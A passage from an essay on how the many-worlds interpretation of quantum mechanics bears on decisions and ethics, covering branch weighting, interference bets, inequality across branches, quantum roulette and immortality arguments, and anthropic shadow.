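| Branches don't recombine | Weights behave like probabilities only if branches don't interfere | An interferometer |

In the Literary Hub extract, Carroll shows how much depends on neutrality by imagining a machine that repeatedly measures an electron's spin, alternately vertically and horizontally, and splits the universe in two each time. If every copy of the universe counts in full, a universe with a total utility of 100 is worth 200 after one measurement and 102,400 after ten. Switching on the machine would be the best thing anyone had ever done, although nobody would notice any difference. A homeowner who reasoned this way would pay extra for an insurer that ran the machine during the signing.

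If the copies count by weight, the universe is worth (1/2 × 100) + (1/2 × 100) = 100 after the first measurement, as before. Carroll adds that physicists have to weight branches the same way for energy to stay constant. This parallel makes the weighting look natural, but it doesn't show that an agent should weight pain the same way.

Neutrality applies only to splitting. Finney (2005) notes in *Re: Many worlds theory of immortality* that copying a mind within one universe doubles its measure. An agent that values extra minds may therefore pay for a copying machine, and it will make the same choice whether it considers one timeline or all of them.

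### Branches that meet again

An interferometer shows what goes wrong when possible paths recombine. A half-silvered mirror divides a photon's amplitude between two paths, and a second one brings the paths together in front of detectors A and B. At A, each path contributes an amplitude of 1/2. At B, one path contributes 1/2 and the other −1/2:

Probability of A: (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1

Probability of B: (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0

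Every photon reaches A. As with the two slits, an agent that assumes the photon took one unknown path wrongly calculates a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for each detector. If a bet wins $20 on A and loses $100 on B, this agent values it at −$40 and declines a certain gain of $20.

An agent that considers only one path will also misjudge the effects of its own acts. Sliding a piece of glass of the right thickness into one path reverses the sign of that path's amplitude, and every photon then goes to B. An agent that assumes the photon is on the other path has no reason to care about the glass, because it wrongly treats what happens on the path it leaves out as the same whatever it does.

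The mistake is to treat the photon's paths as timelines before decoherence has separated them. People who believe in a single history don't make this mistake. In collapse theories nothing has collapsed yet, and in pilot-wave theories the wave takes both paths, so all these theories predict A. If a stray molecule records which path the photon took, the interference disappears and the bet really is worth −40.

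The theories would make different predictions if someone could send a whole agent down both paths and bring the two branches back together. Suppose the agent is offered the same bet, this time on whether it will reach A itself. Its credence is 0.3 in many worlds and 0.7 in a theory on which it would already have collapsed onto one path. Its probability of reaching A is (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 1/2) = 0.65, which makes the bet worth −22. It should accept only if its credence in many worlds is above 2/3. So the agent can't ignore how many timelines there are, but nobody is close to being able to offer such a bet.

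Ordinary branches don't interfere with each other again because of how the universe began. Stoica (2022) points out in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation* that if the branches for "up" and "down" did interfere again, an agent that had just seen "up" could repeat the measurement and get "down". Decoherence prevents this only if the universe started in a very special state, much like the one physicists need to explain why entropy increases. Stoica argues that every major interpretation needs special initial conditions for its records to be reliable, so the agent relies on similar conditions whenever it trusts a memory.

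### If everything happens anyway

Some people think that many worlds makes choosing pointless. In *The Multiverse Pandemic* (2022), the physicist Nicolas Gisin complains that if all alternatives happen "on an equal footing", nobody can make a real choice. He is more certain of his own freedom than of any equation, so he concludes that many worlds is false. A homeowner who accepts many worlds might conclude instead that thinking about insurance is pointless, because one successor will buy the policy and another won't.

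But the alternatives have different weights. In *Morality and Many Worlds*, Finney (2002) argues that your decision changes the proportion of universes in which you do one thing or the other, and that you should shift it towards whatever you care about most. If a careful homeowner buys the policy on branches with a weight of 0.999 and declines it on the rest, the weighted total is (0.999 × 94) + (0.001 × 93) = 93.999.

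The homeowner could instead leave the decision to Universe Splitter, a phone app that Carroll describes. The app sends a signal to a laboratory in Switzerland, where a photon hits a half-silvered mirror and its path determines the answer. Using the app guarantees that some successor makes the better choice, but another makes the worse one, so the total drops to (0.5 × 94) + (0.5 × 93) = 93.5.

Most decisions aren't like this. Stoica imagines Alice choosing between coffee and tea. If she wants both, her state may develop into one branch with coffee and another with tea. If she wants only coffee, the amplitude for tea is zero and there is no branch on which she chooses it. The amplitude is probably not exactly zero in a real brain, which Finney suspects can amplify tiny quantum differences until they affect a decision. But a choice that goes against everything Alice wants may still have a very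 small weight.

Egan's story *Singleton* describes a computer that runs a mind so that each decision goes only one way. Finney, responding to the story, doubts that anyone needs such a computer, because an ordinary one already gives the same output on every branch where it gets the same input. Differences in the surroundings would still lead counterparts to decide differently, and no computer can prevent that. This seems no reason for despair, since a good decision-maker *should* choose differently when the circumstances differ.

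The equations determine all the weights, so nobody can change them. But the weights still depend on the agent's reasoning, which is part of what the equations describe, just as a calculator's answer depends on its circuits. If the policy cost $2,000, the same homeowner would decline it on nearly all branches. Compatibilists hold that this dependence is enough for free choice. Gisin rejects determinism altogether, but his objection also applies to pilot-wave theories, which are deterministic and have a single history.

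Finney gives the example of a driver who speeds down a residential street and hits nobody, though on some branches a child ran out. Finney says the driver caused actual harm by reducing the measure of the lives of the children on that street. Suppose speeding raises the weight of the branches where a child dies from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The driver should slow down whether they consider one timeline or all of them, but this doesn't settle how much to blame the driver afterwards.

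In a single history, people usually blame a reckless driver who kills a child more than an equally reckless one who gets home safely. In many worlds, every reckless driver has some successors who kill a child and others who get home safely. So does a careful driver, who kills a child on branches with a weight of one in a million. If killing someone on any branch makes a person guilty, then everyone who drives is guilty. We could make blame proportional to weight, but that moral principle doesn't follow from the rule for choosing acts.

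Paul Tappenden argues in *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) that we should ignore bizarre futures of very low weight when making decisions, but he doubts that their existence is morally harmless. He gives the case of a patient whose treatment involves quantum processes with several outcomes. If the treatment cures the patient on branches with a total weight of 0.999 and kills the patient on the rest, a doctor who believes in a single history can hope that nobody will die, while one who believes in many worlds knows that some successor of the patient will. Carroll thinks that many worlds doesn't affect rule-based moral theories, because they judge acts rather than outcomes. But many people accept a rule that permits a small risk of death and forbids certain death, and they would have to decide which this treatment involves.

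## Which values make other timelines matter to a choice?

One-timeline reasoning works for an agent that values the whole as the weighted sum of its branches. Some common values, such as equality between branches, don't take this form.

### Equality between branches

Suppose the agent is choosing a plan for a town before a measurement with two equally weighted readings, "up" and "down". Under the safe plan, everyone's welfare will be 45 after either reading. Under the risky plan, everyone's welfare will be 100 after an "up" reading and 0 after a "down" reading. These numbers measure how well people's lives go, so they already account for the fact that an extra dollar helps the rich less than the poor.

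Safe: (0.5 × 45) + (0.5 × 45) = 45

Risky: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 50

By the weighted sum, the risky plan is better whether there is one timeline or many.

If only one reading will occur, neither plan leads to any inequality, because everyone in the town will be equally well off. But if both will occur, the risky plan leads to one flourishing town and one miserable one. An agent that dislikes this can subtract a penalty, such as half the average gap in welfare between two people picked at random by weight. Under the risky plan, the two people are on different branches half the time, so the average gap is 50 and the penalty is 25:

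Risky, with penalty: 50 − 25 = 25

Safe, with penalty: 45 − 0 = 45

This agent should choose the risky plan if there is a single history and the safe plan if there are many worlds. If its credence in many worlds is 0.3, the risky plan is worth (0.7 × 50) + (0.3 × 25) = 42.5, which is less than the safe plan is worth, so it should choose the safe plan. It should choose the risky plan only if its credence in many worlds is below 0.2.

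Sean Carroll encountered this argument in December 2022 when he interviewed the philosopher Lara Buchak on his podcast. The transcript is on his website, Preposterous Universe. Buchak thinks a rational agent may give bad outcomes more influence than their probabilities alone would. She asked Carroll to imagine a hundred possible future Seans. He could give each of them a million dollars, or he could give 98 of them a million, one nothing and one 20 million. If there is only one history, only one of these Seans will exist, so she thought it was up to him how much weight to put on the unluckiest.

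Carroll replied that he had never seen an ethical difference between many worlds and a single random history, and that "this might be a life changing moment for me". Buchak agreed that there might be one, because if all the possible Seans are actual, he is dividing money among a hundred people, and many of us think the worst off deserve extra consideration. She suggested that he could avoid this conclusion, since different principles might apply when all the people are him. Carroll rejected the suggestion because he thinks his successors are separate people once they exist.

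Two months later, Carroll had changed his mind. In Mindscape's *AMA* (2023), a listener pointed out that all his future selves would remember making the decision. Carroll agreed and said that none of them would have a right to complain. He called many worlds "just a distraction" in this case and said that the analysis is the same as with ordinary probabilities.

This second answer is right for some agents. Buchak suggests that in a coin flip many people in effect give the worse outcome a weight of 3/4 and the better one 1/4. With those weights, the risky plan is worth (3/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 100) = 25, the same as with the inequality penalty. An agent who is already this cautious will choose the safe plan whether or not there are many worlds. Many worlds changes the choice only if the agent minds inequality between actual people more than it minds risk.

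The point about complaints is weaker. Carroll's successors may have no complaint, but the people on the "down" branch in the town example didn't choose the risky plan. Buchak thinks we should be as risk-averse as is reasonable when we decide for others. So an agent who regards its successors as other people has some reason to be more careful with them than with its own single future.

### Does inequality matter between people who never meet?

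One natural reply is that inequality between branches is harmless. Much of what is bad about inequality depends on contact between people, as when the rich use their money to control the poor. People on the "down" branch will never take orders from people on the "up" branch or see how well they live. Once the branches have separated, no one can move welfare from one to the other.

Someone may still think that inequality is bad in itself, even between people who never meet. But then the agent can't ignore branches that have already split off. Suppose the town has seen one reading, and its counterparts on the other branch have half the total weight. The town can now take a sure 35, or it can gamble on a second fair measurement that gives everyone either 100 or 0. The table subtracts the same penalty as before from the average over all branches:

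| Counterparts' welfare | Sure 35 | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 − 8.75 = 8.75 | 25 − 18.75 = 6.25 | Sure 35 |
| 100 | 67.5 − 16.25 = 51.25 | 75 − 18.75 = 56.25 | Gamble |

The town has the same two options in both rows and can't affect its counterparts, yet it should play safe if they are badly off and gamble if they are well off. By the same reasoning, its choice could depend on how well people lived in the twelfth century. Few people who care about equality would accept this.

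An agent can avoid this by caring about how badly off people are instead of about the gaps between them. On this view, called prioritarianism, a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off, whoever else exists. For example, the agent might count the square root of each person's welfare. The safe plan is worth √45, or about 6.7, and the risky plan is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. This agent also chooses the safe plan, but its values add up across branches, so it can ignore the counterparts and reason as if there were one timeline. In the interview *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Wiblin compares the change that many worlds might make to someone's ethics with a switch to prioritarianism.

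Believing in many worlds could also make an agent *less* cautious. The internet essay *Ethics in Many Worlds* reports Hal Finney's suggestion that believers in many worlds should maximise expected value even if they were previously averse to risk. In the town example, if only the weighted total over all branches matters, the risky plan is certain to produce 50 and the safe plan 45, so even a very cautious agent should prefer the risky plan.

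*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion without quantum branching. In Wilkinson's example, someone can save one drowning person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. Buchak's theory allows an agent to square the probability, which makes the gamble worth 38 × (1/37)², or about 0.03 lives. But if about 17,000 people face the same choice independently, the total number saved by gambling is so predictable that the same rule favours the gamble. Wilkinson argues that a huge universe contains at least that many similar agents, and that an agent who treats its own choice as evidence about theirs should therefore act as if it were risk-neutral.

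The effect of many worlds on caution depends on what the agent was being cautious about. An agent that wanted to avoid a bad total can relax, because the total across all branches is certain. But because someone in some branch will be very badly off, an agent that wanted to prevent that has no reason to relax.

### Wanting different successors

An agent may also want its successors to lead different lives. Wallace reports an example that Adam Elga gave at a seminar. Someone could succeed as a physicist or as a musician and slightly prefers physics, but they would rather be a physicist on some branches and a musician on others than a physicist on all of them.

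Let a career in physics be worth 10, one in music 9, and having both kinds of successor an extra 2. The agent can become a physicist on every branch, or let a fair quantum measurement decide:

Physicist on every branch: 10

Physicist on half, musician on half: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 9) + 2 = 11.5

In a single history the agent will have only one career, so the measurement is worth 9.5 and the agent should choose physics. If many worlds is true, an agent who wants variety but reasons as if there were one timeline will therefore choose wrongly.

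Wallace doesn't share the preference, but he has two replies. The first is that something similar happens without branching. Suppose you have one square of chocolate left and two friends, Alice and Bob. If you had to choose, you would give it to Alice, but you would much rather toss a coin. This looks inconsistent because the coin may give the chocolate to Bob, but you want someone to get it *fairly*. Ordinary decision theory can handle the preference once we include fairness in the description of the outcomes.

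His other reply is about an agent who forgets making the decision. A successor who is about to become a musician but would rather be a physicist will then change their mind.

The first reply shows that wanting variety needn't be irrational, but it doesn't justify considering only one timeline. Unlike the fairness of a coin toss, which is a fact about a single history, whether a musician has a physicist counterpart is a fact about other branches. An agent that includes it in the description of an outcome is therefore already considering more than one timeline.

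The second reply works only while the choice is easy to reverse. After ten years at a conservatory, a musician who once slightly preferred physics has good reason to carry on with music. Wallace grants that neither reply covers every case. One exception is an agent who must start one of two different civilisations on a newly habitable planet. He thinks such cases are contrived and don't affect everyday decisions.

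Wanting variety across timelines is reasonable if one simply wants certain things to exist. Someone who loves both music and physics might want the universe to contain both a particular symphony and a particular theorem. Wanting variety makes less sense as a way of caring about one's successors, since none of them is better off because another has a different job.

### Making sure that someone survives

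People on internet forums have suggested using quantum randomness to guard against human extinction. Suppose there are two plans, exactly one of which would prevent a catastrophe. Nobody knows which plan would work, and there is time to try only one. The answer is the same on every branch, like an uncomputed digit of pi. If people on every branch adopt plan A, either every branch survives or none does. But if a fair quantum measurement decides between the plans, the right plan is used on branches with half of the total weight.

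Pick one plan: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5 expected surviving weight

Quantum coin: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 expected surviving weight

An agent that wants as much surviving weight as possible, and values every part of it equally, should be indifferent. Let V(w) be the value of having a weight w of branches survive. The coin is worth V(0.5), while picking one plan is worth the average of V(0) and V(1). The coin is therefore better only if the first half of the surviving weight is worth more than the second half. For example, if V is the square root of w, the coin is worth about 0.71 and picking a plan is worth 0.5. (An ordinary coin wouldn't do, since it might land the same way on nearly every branch.)

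Such an agent will sacrifice some expected survival to get this guarantee. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of being the right one. Picking A on every branch gives an expected surviving weight of 0.6. The square-root agent does best with a biased quantum coin that chooses A on branches with a total weight of about 0.69 and B on the rest, which gives an expected surviving weight of about 0.54. An agent that cared only about whether *any* branch survives would even prefer a guarantee that one millionth of the total weight survives to a 99.99% chance that all of it does.

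This last agent probably has no need for the coin, because the outcome of a real catastrophe depends partly on chance. Quantum differences can affect the weather and the genes people inherit, so some branches will probably survive even under the wrong plan. If the right plan saves 98% of the total weight and the wrong one saves 2%, some branches survive either way. The square-root agent still prefers the coin, by about 0.71 to 0.57, because it wants a substantial share to survive.

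The coin also guarantees that half the branches, by weight, will perish. With the coin, the probability before the measurement that at least 40% of branches by weight survive rises from 1/2 to 1, and so does the probability that at least 40% perish. An agent that likes the first guarantee needs a reason not to be equally troubled by the second.

There are such reasons for some things. If a library owns the only two copies of a poem, losing the second copy is much worse than losing the first. Someone who values humanity for its art and knowledge might view surviving branches similarly. But people's lives aren't valuable only as copies of something. The survival of children on other branches doesn't compensate a child who would have lived on this one, whether those branches have 1% of the total weight or 99%. If we care about people for their own sake, the second half of the surviving weight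 matters as much as the first, and the coin has no advantage.

### Does the future matter more because branches multiply?

*Ethics in Many Worlds* considers the more radical possibility that value adds up across branches. In its example, every branch splits into ten copies each day, and you can book either five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days' time. You should wait, because by then you will have 10^10 successors, who will enjoy 20 billion hours between them. But if your dentist offers a one-hour procedure today or a half-hour one in ten days, you should go today, because waiting would lead to five billion hours in the chair. The example concerns what is best overall, not what is best for you, and the reasoning is the same if you are booking for somebody else.

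An agent might have to follow this even if they think it is very unlikely to be right. At odds of one in a million, the later spa visit still has an expected value of about 20,000 hours.

An agent that accepts branching indifference will reject the argument, because a split that changes nothing for anyone can't make a spa visit more valuable. Each of the 10^10 successors has a branch weight of 10^−10, so the weighted total is:

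Today: 1 × 5 = 5 hours

In ten days: 10^10 × 10^−10 × 2 = 2 hours

The essay reports that a philosopher of physics, when consulted, thought the argument probably depends on being able to count branches. It replies that people and minds are also hard to count exactly, but there can still be more of them than before. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the number is imprecise, but not to Wallace's stronger claim that even the approximate ratios between numbers of branches depend on the description one uses. If he is right, nobody can say whether there will be ten times as many branches tomorrow or a million times as many.

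Wallace gave a different reply when Wiblin asked him a similar question. He compared kicking a kitten now with kicking it in ten minutes, after he has split into a million successors. Either way, he said, the result is a million branches in which he kicked a kitten, so the order doesn't matter.

This works if one counts complete histories. But if branches share a past, the early kick hurts one kitten, while the later kick hurts a million. The first kitten's successors may all remember the kick, but remembering pain isn't the same as feeling it. Anyone who counts experiences without weighting the branches will therefore wrongly conclude that the later kick is worse.

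The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, denies that the number of people grows. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who says that the number of universes doesn't increase exponentially over time. Vinding suggests picturing the worlds as an intertwining rope instead of a branching tree: the worlds always existed and only diverge. On this view there were a million kittens all along, and Wallace's reply is correct. But the equations don't require this description of branching, just as they don't require Wilson's separate worlds.

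The opposite worry is that our actions matter less and less because the weight of our own branch keeps shrinking. Wallace compares this to population growth. The world has more people than it used to, but hurting one of them is no less bad. Shrinking the value of every option by the same factor also can't change which option is best.

### People on branches with little weight

If weights determine how much an outcome counts, people on low-weight branches seem to count for less. *Ethics in Many Worlds* calls this strange, because an experience matters for what it is like and, as Vaidman noted, nobody feels the weight of their branch. Your branch today also has far less weight than the one you were on yesterday, but a headache today is no less important than one yesterday.

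There is no independent reason to think that people on low-weight branches have fainter experiences. They have the same kinds of brains as everyone else and describe their pain in the same way. If lower weight did make experiences fainter, all our experiences would have been fading rapidly since birth.

A commenter on the essay gives a better answer by comparing weight to the number of people who have an experience. If a thousand people have a headache, each headache hurts as much as it would if only one person had it, but there is more reason to prevent a thousand headaches than one. Similarly, weight affects how much a pain adds to the total when an agent compares branches, but it needn't affect how bad the pain is for the person who feels it.

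This is only an analogy, since a branch with nine times the weight doesn't contain nine times as many people. Still, suppose a patient will be in equally severe pain after the measurement whichever reading occurs, and a nurse has to decide beforehand whether a machine will release the painkiller on "up", which has a weight of 0.999999, or on "down". If we give up weights and count the patient on each branch equally, the nurse has no reason to prefer "up". In a single history, a nurse who didn't care whether the machine worked almost always or almost never would be grossly negligent.

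After the measurement, a patient on a low-weight branch should get the same care as anyone else. A doctor on the "down" branch can help only the patient who is there, and all the doctor's options have the same tiny weight. People on low-weight branches count for less only when someone has to choose, before the split, between helping them and helping people on branches of greater weight.

### Should a believer in many worlds be more careful?

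In a passage that Vinding quotes, the philosopher David Pearce says that, given many worlds, drivers should be "ultracautious" rather than just cautious, to minimise the number of branches on which they injure anyone. He accepts that every driver will still leave some "trail of mayhem" on low-density branches, and thinks that the whole world should reconsider which risks are acceptable.

Vinding agrees that most of us should be more careful, but doesn't think many worlds is the reason. He points out that extreme caution also harms people. Suppose a nurse is driving to an urgent house call. At normal speed, she kills someone on the road on branches with a weight of 2 in ten million. At a crawl, that weight drops to 0.5 in ten million, but her patient dies because she came too late on branches with a weight of 5 in ten million. Driving at a crawl therefore raises the total weight of branches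 with a death from 2 to 5.5 in ten million.

Vinding also argues that a small probability of a terrible outcome is as much worth avoiding in a single history as in many branches, because the expected suffering is the same. If the universe is large enough, every accident with even a small probability already happens somewhere in it, even without quantum branching. Someone who sees no reason to drive more slowly in the fact that accidents happen in distant galaxies has no obvious reason to slow down because they happen in other branches.

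The comparison with distant galaxies is less convincing than the argument about expected suffering, because this driver harmed the victims on other branches, while other drivers harmed the victims in distant galaxies. But the argument about expected suffering won't persuade someone who thinks that a small amount of certain harm is worse than a small risk of harm.

Wallace takes this possibility seriously in his interview with Wiblin. Someone who once drove home drunk without an accident may realise that people died on other branches, and that their suffering was just as real. Such a person might decide that killing someone on a low-weight branch is much worse than running a small risk of doing so. As in his reply to Price, Wallace accepts that they can count the harm as worse than they did before. He hasn't changed his own values in this way, and he thinks anyone who had thought clearly about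 drunk driving should already have been very worried about it.

He adds that if many worlds is true, it has been true all along, so branch weights are what people were estimating whenever they estimated risks. When astronomers discovered that the stars were suns, it didn't become less wrong to let a child starve. This argument makes it unlikely that all of our everyday morality is mistaken, but learning something that was always true can still give us a reason to change. If a factory's owners learn that its waste has always poisoned a village downstream, they can't justify continuing by pointing out that it always has.

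If a driver accepts many worlds and decides to treat every death as ten times as bad as before, that may be a good reason to give up small conveniences, such as arriving five minutes earlier. But it doesn't change what the nurse should do, because the deaths of patients who wait too long are also ten times as bad. She should still drive at normal speed, since the harm is then 20 instead of 55 on the new scale.

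## May an agent leave out the timelines in which it dies?

The calculations so far have counted every branch on which something bad happens. Some people think an agent may leave out the branches on which it dies, because it won't be there to experience them.

The idea comes from a thought experiment called quantum roulette. A fair quantum measurement controls a device that does nothing on "up" and kills the agent on "down", too fast for the agent to notice. If the agent takes part, its successor on "up" gets a small prize. Suppose the agent's current life is worth 100, that life with the prize 101, and death 0.

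| | Counting all branches | Counting only branches with a survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 × 100 = 100 | 1 × 100 = 100 |
| Take part | (0.5 × 101) + (0.5 × 0) = 50.5 | (0.5 × 101) / 0.5 = 101 |
| Better choice | Refuse | Take part |

The two calculations differ because the second divides by 0.5, the weight of the branches with a survivor. If the agent had refused, it would have had a life worth 100 on the "down" branches too, so by taking part it loses 0.5 × 100 = 50 there. The first calculation includes this loss, but the second leaves out the branches where it occurs. The second would therefore still give 101 if the agent survived on only a millionth of the total weight.

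The thought experiment gives nobody a reason to risk death. Many worlds may be false, and many of its leading supporters reject the second calculation. Real dangers also injure people and leave others to grieve. Even an agent that was 90% sure of both many worlds and the second calculation would value taking part at (0.9 × 101) + (0.1 × 50.5) = 95.95, which is less than the 100 it already has. (Anyone drawn to the idea because they are thinking about suicide should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust.)

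### Expecting only what one can experience

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) calls people who expect to survive "immortalists" and their opponents "mortalists". It classes Max Tegmark as an immortalist because of a 1998 paper, and Carroll, Papineau and Wallace as mortalists. Tegmark has since written that the experimenter should expect only the ordinary probability of survival.

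The best-known argument for expecting to survive comes from David Lewis's 2001 lecture on Schrödinger's cat, the animal in a sealed box whose life depends on a quantum event. Lewis argued that the experience of being dead "should never be expected to any degree at all", since there is no such experience (quoted in the blog post *Expecting Immortality*, 2007). He concluded that the cat should divide its expectations among the branches on which it lives, and so be confident of surviving. Lewis thought the same would hold for people in any danger.

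The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* traces this view to a story Lewis read in about 1960. In the story, a company claims to send its customers by matter transmitter, but it copies them and kills the originals. Lewis didn't find this very wicked, provided the originals suffered nothing. In a 2001 letter he wrote, "One surviving branch is good enough."

The copying machine is a poor analogy for branching, even for someone who would happily use it. It leaves one living traveller on every branch that had one before, whereas quantum roulette leaves a living agent on only half of the total weight. An agent that cares about weight can agree that it doesn't need two successors and still mind having no successor on half of the weight.

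*Expecting Immortality* suggests that expectations can also be negative. If one successor sees the danger coming and then dies, the agent should, to some degree, expect to see the danger and then experience nothing more. The post leaves open whether an agent can also expect to end up on a branch where it has no further experiences at all.

Lewis didn't welcome his own conclusion, because an agent that is certain to survive every danger may still suffer worse and worse injuries. He thought this was a reason to hope that the many-worlds interpretation is false, but not a reason to believe that it is.

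### What will happen, and what one will experience

In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau answers the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, who had argued that a theory closely related to many worlds would require people to ignore the risk of death. Papineau points out that this argument depends on counting only the outcomes in which the agent has a living successor. If the agent counts every outcome, it should refuse to get in the box, as it would in a single history. Papineau considers three reasons for leaving deaths out and rejects all of them.

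One argument for leaving them out is that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any can't be bad. Papineau replies that someone can reasonably care whether their secret garden will flourish after they die, even if nobody will ever see it. And if a future life is valuable, an outcome that lacks it is worse. The argument would also imply that sudden death is harmless even if there is only one timeline. Carroll says the same in the Literary Hub extract. He points out that we are upset *now* at the prospect of losing our future, and he thinks we can reasonably want a long life for all our successors.

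Another reason is that the survivor will be certain of having survived. But the survivor knows the result, and the agent deciding whether to take part doesn't. Papineau calls it premature to give the agent the survivor's probability of 100% when half the weight still leads to death.

The last reason is that a branch might exist only if a mind experiences it, in which case there would be no branches on which the agent dies unobserved. But decoherence separates branches whether or not anyone is watching. Papineau adds that such a theory would be no comfort if it implied that there was no danger in acts that would probably destroy all conscious life. On Baxter's future-record model, too, an outcome keeps its probability when nobody is left to record it.

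David Lewis also thought that the many-worlds interpretation had a problem with probability. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, argues that the problem isn't real and that many worlds accounts for probability better than orthodox views do.

### The costs of expecting to die

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that mortalists must accept something many of them reject if they deny that an agent should expect to survive. It doesn't claim to prove that an agent should expect this.

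According to the paper, immortalists keep the Born rule but ask, "In which future should I expect to find myself?" This question is only about branches where the agent has a successor, whereas "What will happen?" is about all branches. Similarly, someone who asks what kind of home they could give a child, if they had one, can ignore the futures in which they have no child.

This makes the second question intelligible, but the answer doesn't show an agent what to do. People can know what home they could give a child without knowing whether to have one. Likewise, an agent may correctly work out that any survivor will have a life worth 101, but its choice determines the total weight of the branches that contain a survivor.

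The paper also argues that Wallace's theorem can't settle the dispute. The theorem shows how to weight prizes once an agent has decided what counts as a prize, and immortalists deny that death counts as a prize when the agent considers only its own experience. Wallace says he has no conclusive argument against them.

But they still conflict with his axioms. Suppose that on "down" the agent would have a life worth 99 instead of dying. The game would then be worth (0.5 × 101) + (0.5 × 99) = 100. By the survivors-only calculation, the lethal version is worth 101, so it is better. Yet a successor on "down" who had the choice would take the life worth 99. An agent that prefers the lethal version violates diachronic consistency, because it wants that successor to have an outcome the successor would refuse.

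An immortalist can reply that if death comes at the moment of the split, there is no such successor. *The Costs* restricts its argument to cases like this. Its main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches without warning. But if ordinary weights apply whenever there is a delay, then a delay too short for anyone to notice lowers the value of taking part from 101 to 50.5, and it is hard to see why such a short delay should make so large a difference.

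The paper argues that mortalists must either suppose that one successor was the agent all along or insist, without further justification, that rational people care about every branch. The second option seems easier to accept than the paper suggests. An agent that doesn't mind losing most of its future has unusual values, and perhaps no argument can change them. But those values don't come from the many-worlds theory, and an agent that does mind losing most of its future has no reason to stop minding.

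The paper finds no decisive argument either way, so it asks which attitude people could live with. It imagines a future in which the whole world depends on a new kind of fusion reactor. Physicists then discover that the reactors should cause vacuum decay within minutes, although they have been running for over twenty years. People are terrified at first, but they can't stay terrified for decades, and most eventually expect to survive.

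The survivors' calm is believable, since people also get used to living under volcanoes, but getting used to a danger doesn't reduce it. Survivors of an extremely lucky single history would become just as calm, so their calm is no evidence about what to expect in many worlds. The story also leaves out the branches where people died, which carry almost all the weight. If people had refused to run the reactors, there would have been living people on those branches too.

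### Would survival be evidence for many worlds?

As Carroll explains it, Tegmark's original point was that someone who survived many rounds of quantum roulette would have good reason to accept many worlds. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in many worlds and survives ten rounds. Survival has a chance of 1/1,024 if there is one world, and a branch weight of 1/1,024 if there are many. As with ordinary readings, the agent's credence in many worlds rises almost to 1 if its evidence is that *someone* survives, but stays at 1/2 if it uses branch weights.

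A bystander who watched all ten rounds would have been there whatever the outcome. For the bystander, the survival is an improbable series of readings like any other, so it isn't evidence for many worlds. If it were evidence for the survivor, the two would have to disagree even though they saw the same rounds and can tell each other everything they know. They differ only in which person each of them is. Given that both are alive, being the survivor rather than the bystander is no more likely if there are many worlds than if there is a single history, so the survivor's credence in many worlds should also stay at 1/2.

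*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports Papineau's objection that the agent learns not just that there is a survivor but that it is that survivor, which is no more likely if there are many worlds than if there is only one. The paper finds two drawbacks to this objection.

The objection resembles one that the philosopher Roger White made about fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life could not exist if the constants of physics were slightly different. If there are many universes with different constants, it isn't surprising that some contain life, but White argues that this doesn't make life in *this* universe any likelier. Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all expressed sympathy for explaining fine-tuning by many universes, so the paper asks how they can reject the same reasoning about survival.

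The other drawback concerns identity. On Parfit's view, which Carroll cites with approval, only physical and psychological connections make a successor the same person as the agent. If so, "I" can refer only to the survivor after quantum roulette, and "I am the survivor" seems to be a tautology. The agent learns something from that sentence only if there were several people all along and the agent was one of them, as would be the case if worlds were separate from the beginning.

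But an agent can avoid the second problem by using weights. Before the measurement, it can plan what to believe if there is a successor afterwards, without deciding which successor is really itself. The problem about fine-tuning is harder to avoid. As with Baxter's argument about the existence of life, anyone who ignores weights for life but not for survival needs a reason. One possible reason is that the agent in quantum roulette existed before the measurement and could estimate its prospects, while nobody existed before life to estimate the prospects of life.

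A survivor should also consider the more ordinary explanation that the device doesn't work. If the agent at first gave this a credence of 1%, ten survivals raise it to about 91%. An immortalist can't reason this way, because they think survival was certain even with a working device. The fusion story has the same problem. If the reactors would destroy everything in about five minutes on average, the probability of surviving for twenty years is below 10^−900,000. Almost any doubt about the physicists' theory would make it far more likely that the theory is wrong, so the story has to assume that nobody has any doubt.

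An internet essay by Miller and Turchin describes another problem with taking survival for granted. Suppose the agent will survive the night only if its blind guess at an unknown digit of pi is right or if seven quantum coins all land heads. The guess has a 1/10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1/128 chance of all landing heads. Anyone who finds the agent alive in the morning should be about 93% confident that the guess was right:

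0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 0.93

If the agent is certain in the evening that it will wake up, it seems it should already be 93% confident of its guess. This is absurd, because the digit is the same on every branch and the agent has no information about it. The agent could instead keep its credence at 10% and expect to survive by the coin tosses if the guess is wrong. But then it learns nothing by waking up, and it disagrees about the guess with everyone who finds it alive.

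An agent that counts every branch has neither problem. In the evening, its credence in the guess is 10%, and it gives itself about a 10.7% chance of surviving. If it wakes up, its credence in the guess rises to 93%, like everyone else's.

### Judging past dangers from surviving histories

An agent may also leave out timelines by accident when it estimates how dangerous the world has been, because only timelines with survivors contain anyone to study the past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes deadly events look rarer than they are.

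For example, suppose there are 2,000 planets with intelligent life. In any million years, each has a 1/2 chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, which its inhabitants have a 1/10 chance of surviving. About 1,000 planets have no eruption, and another 100 have one and survive it. Of the 1,100 planets that still have inhabitants, only 1 in 11 has an eruption in its record, while the true rate is 1 in 2, or 5.5 times higher.

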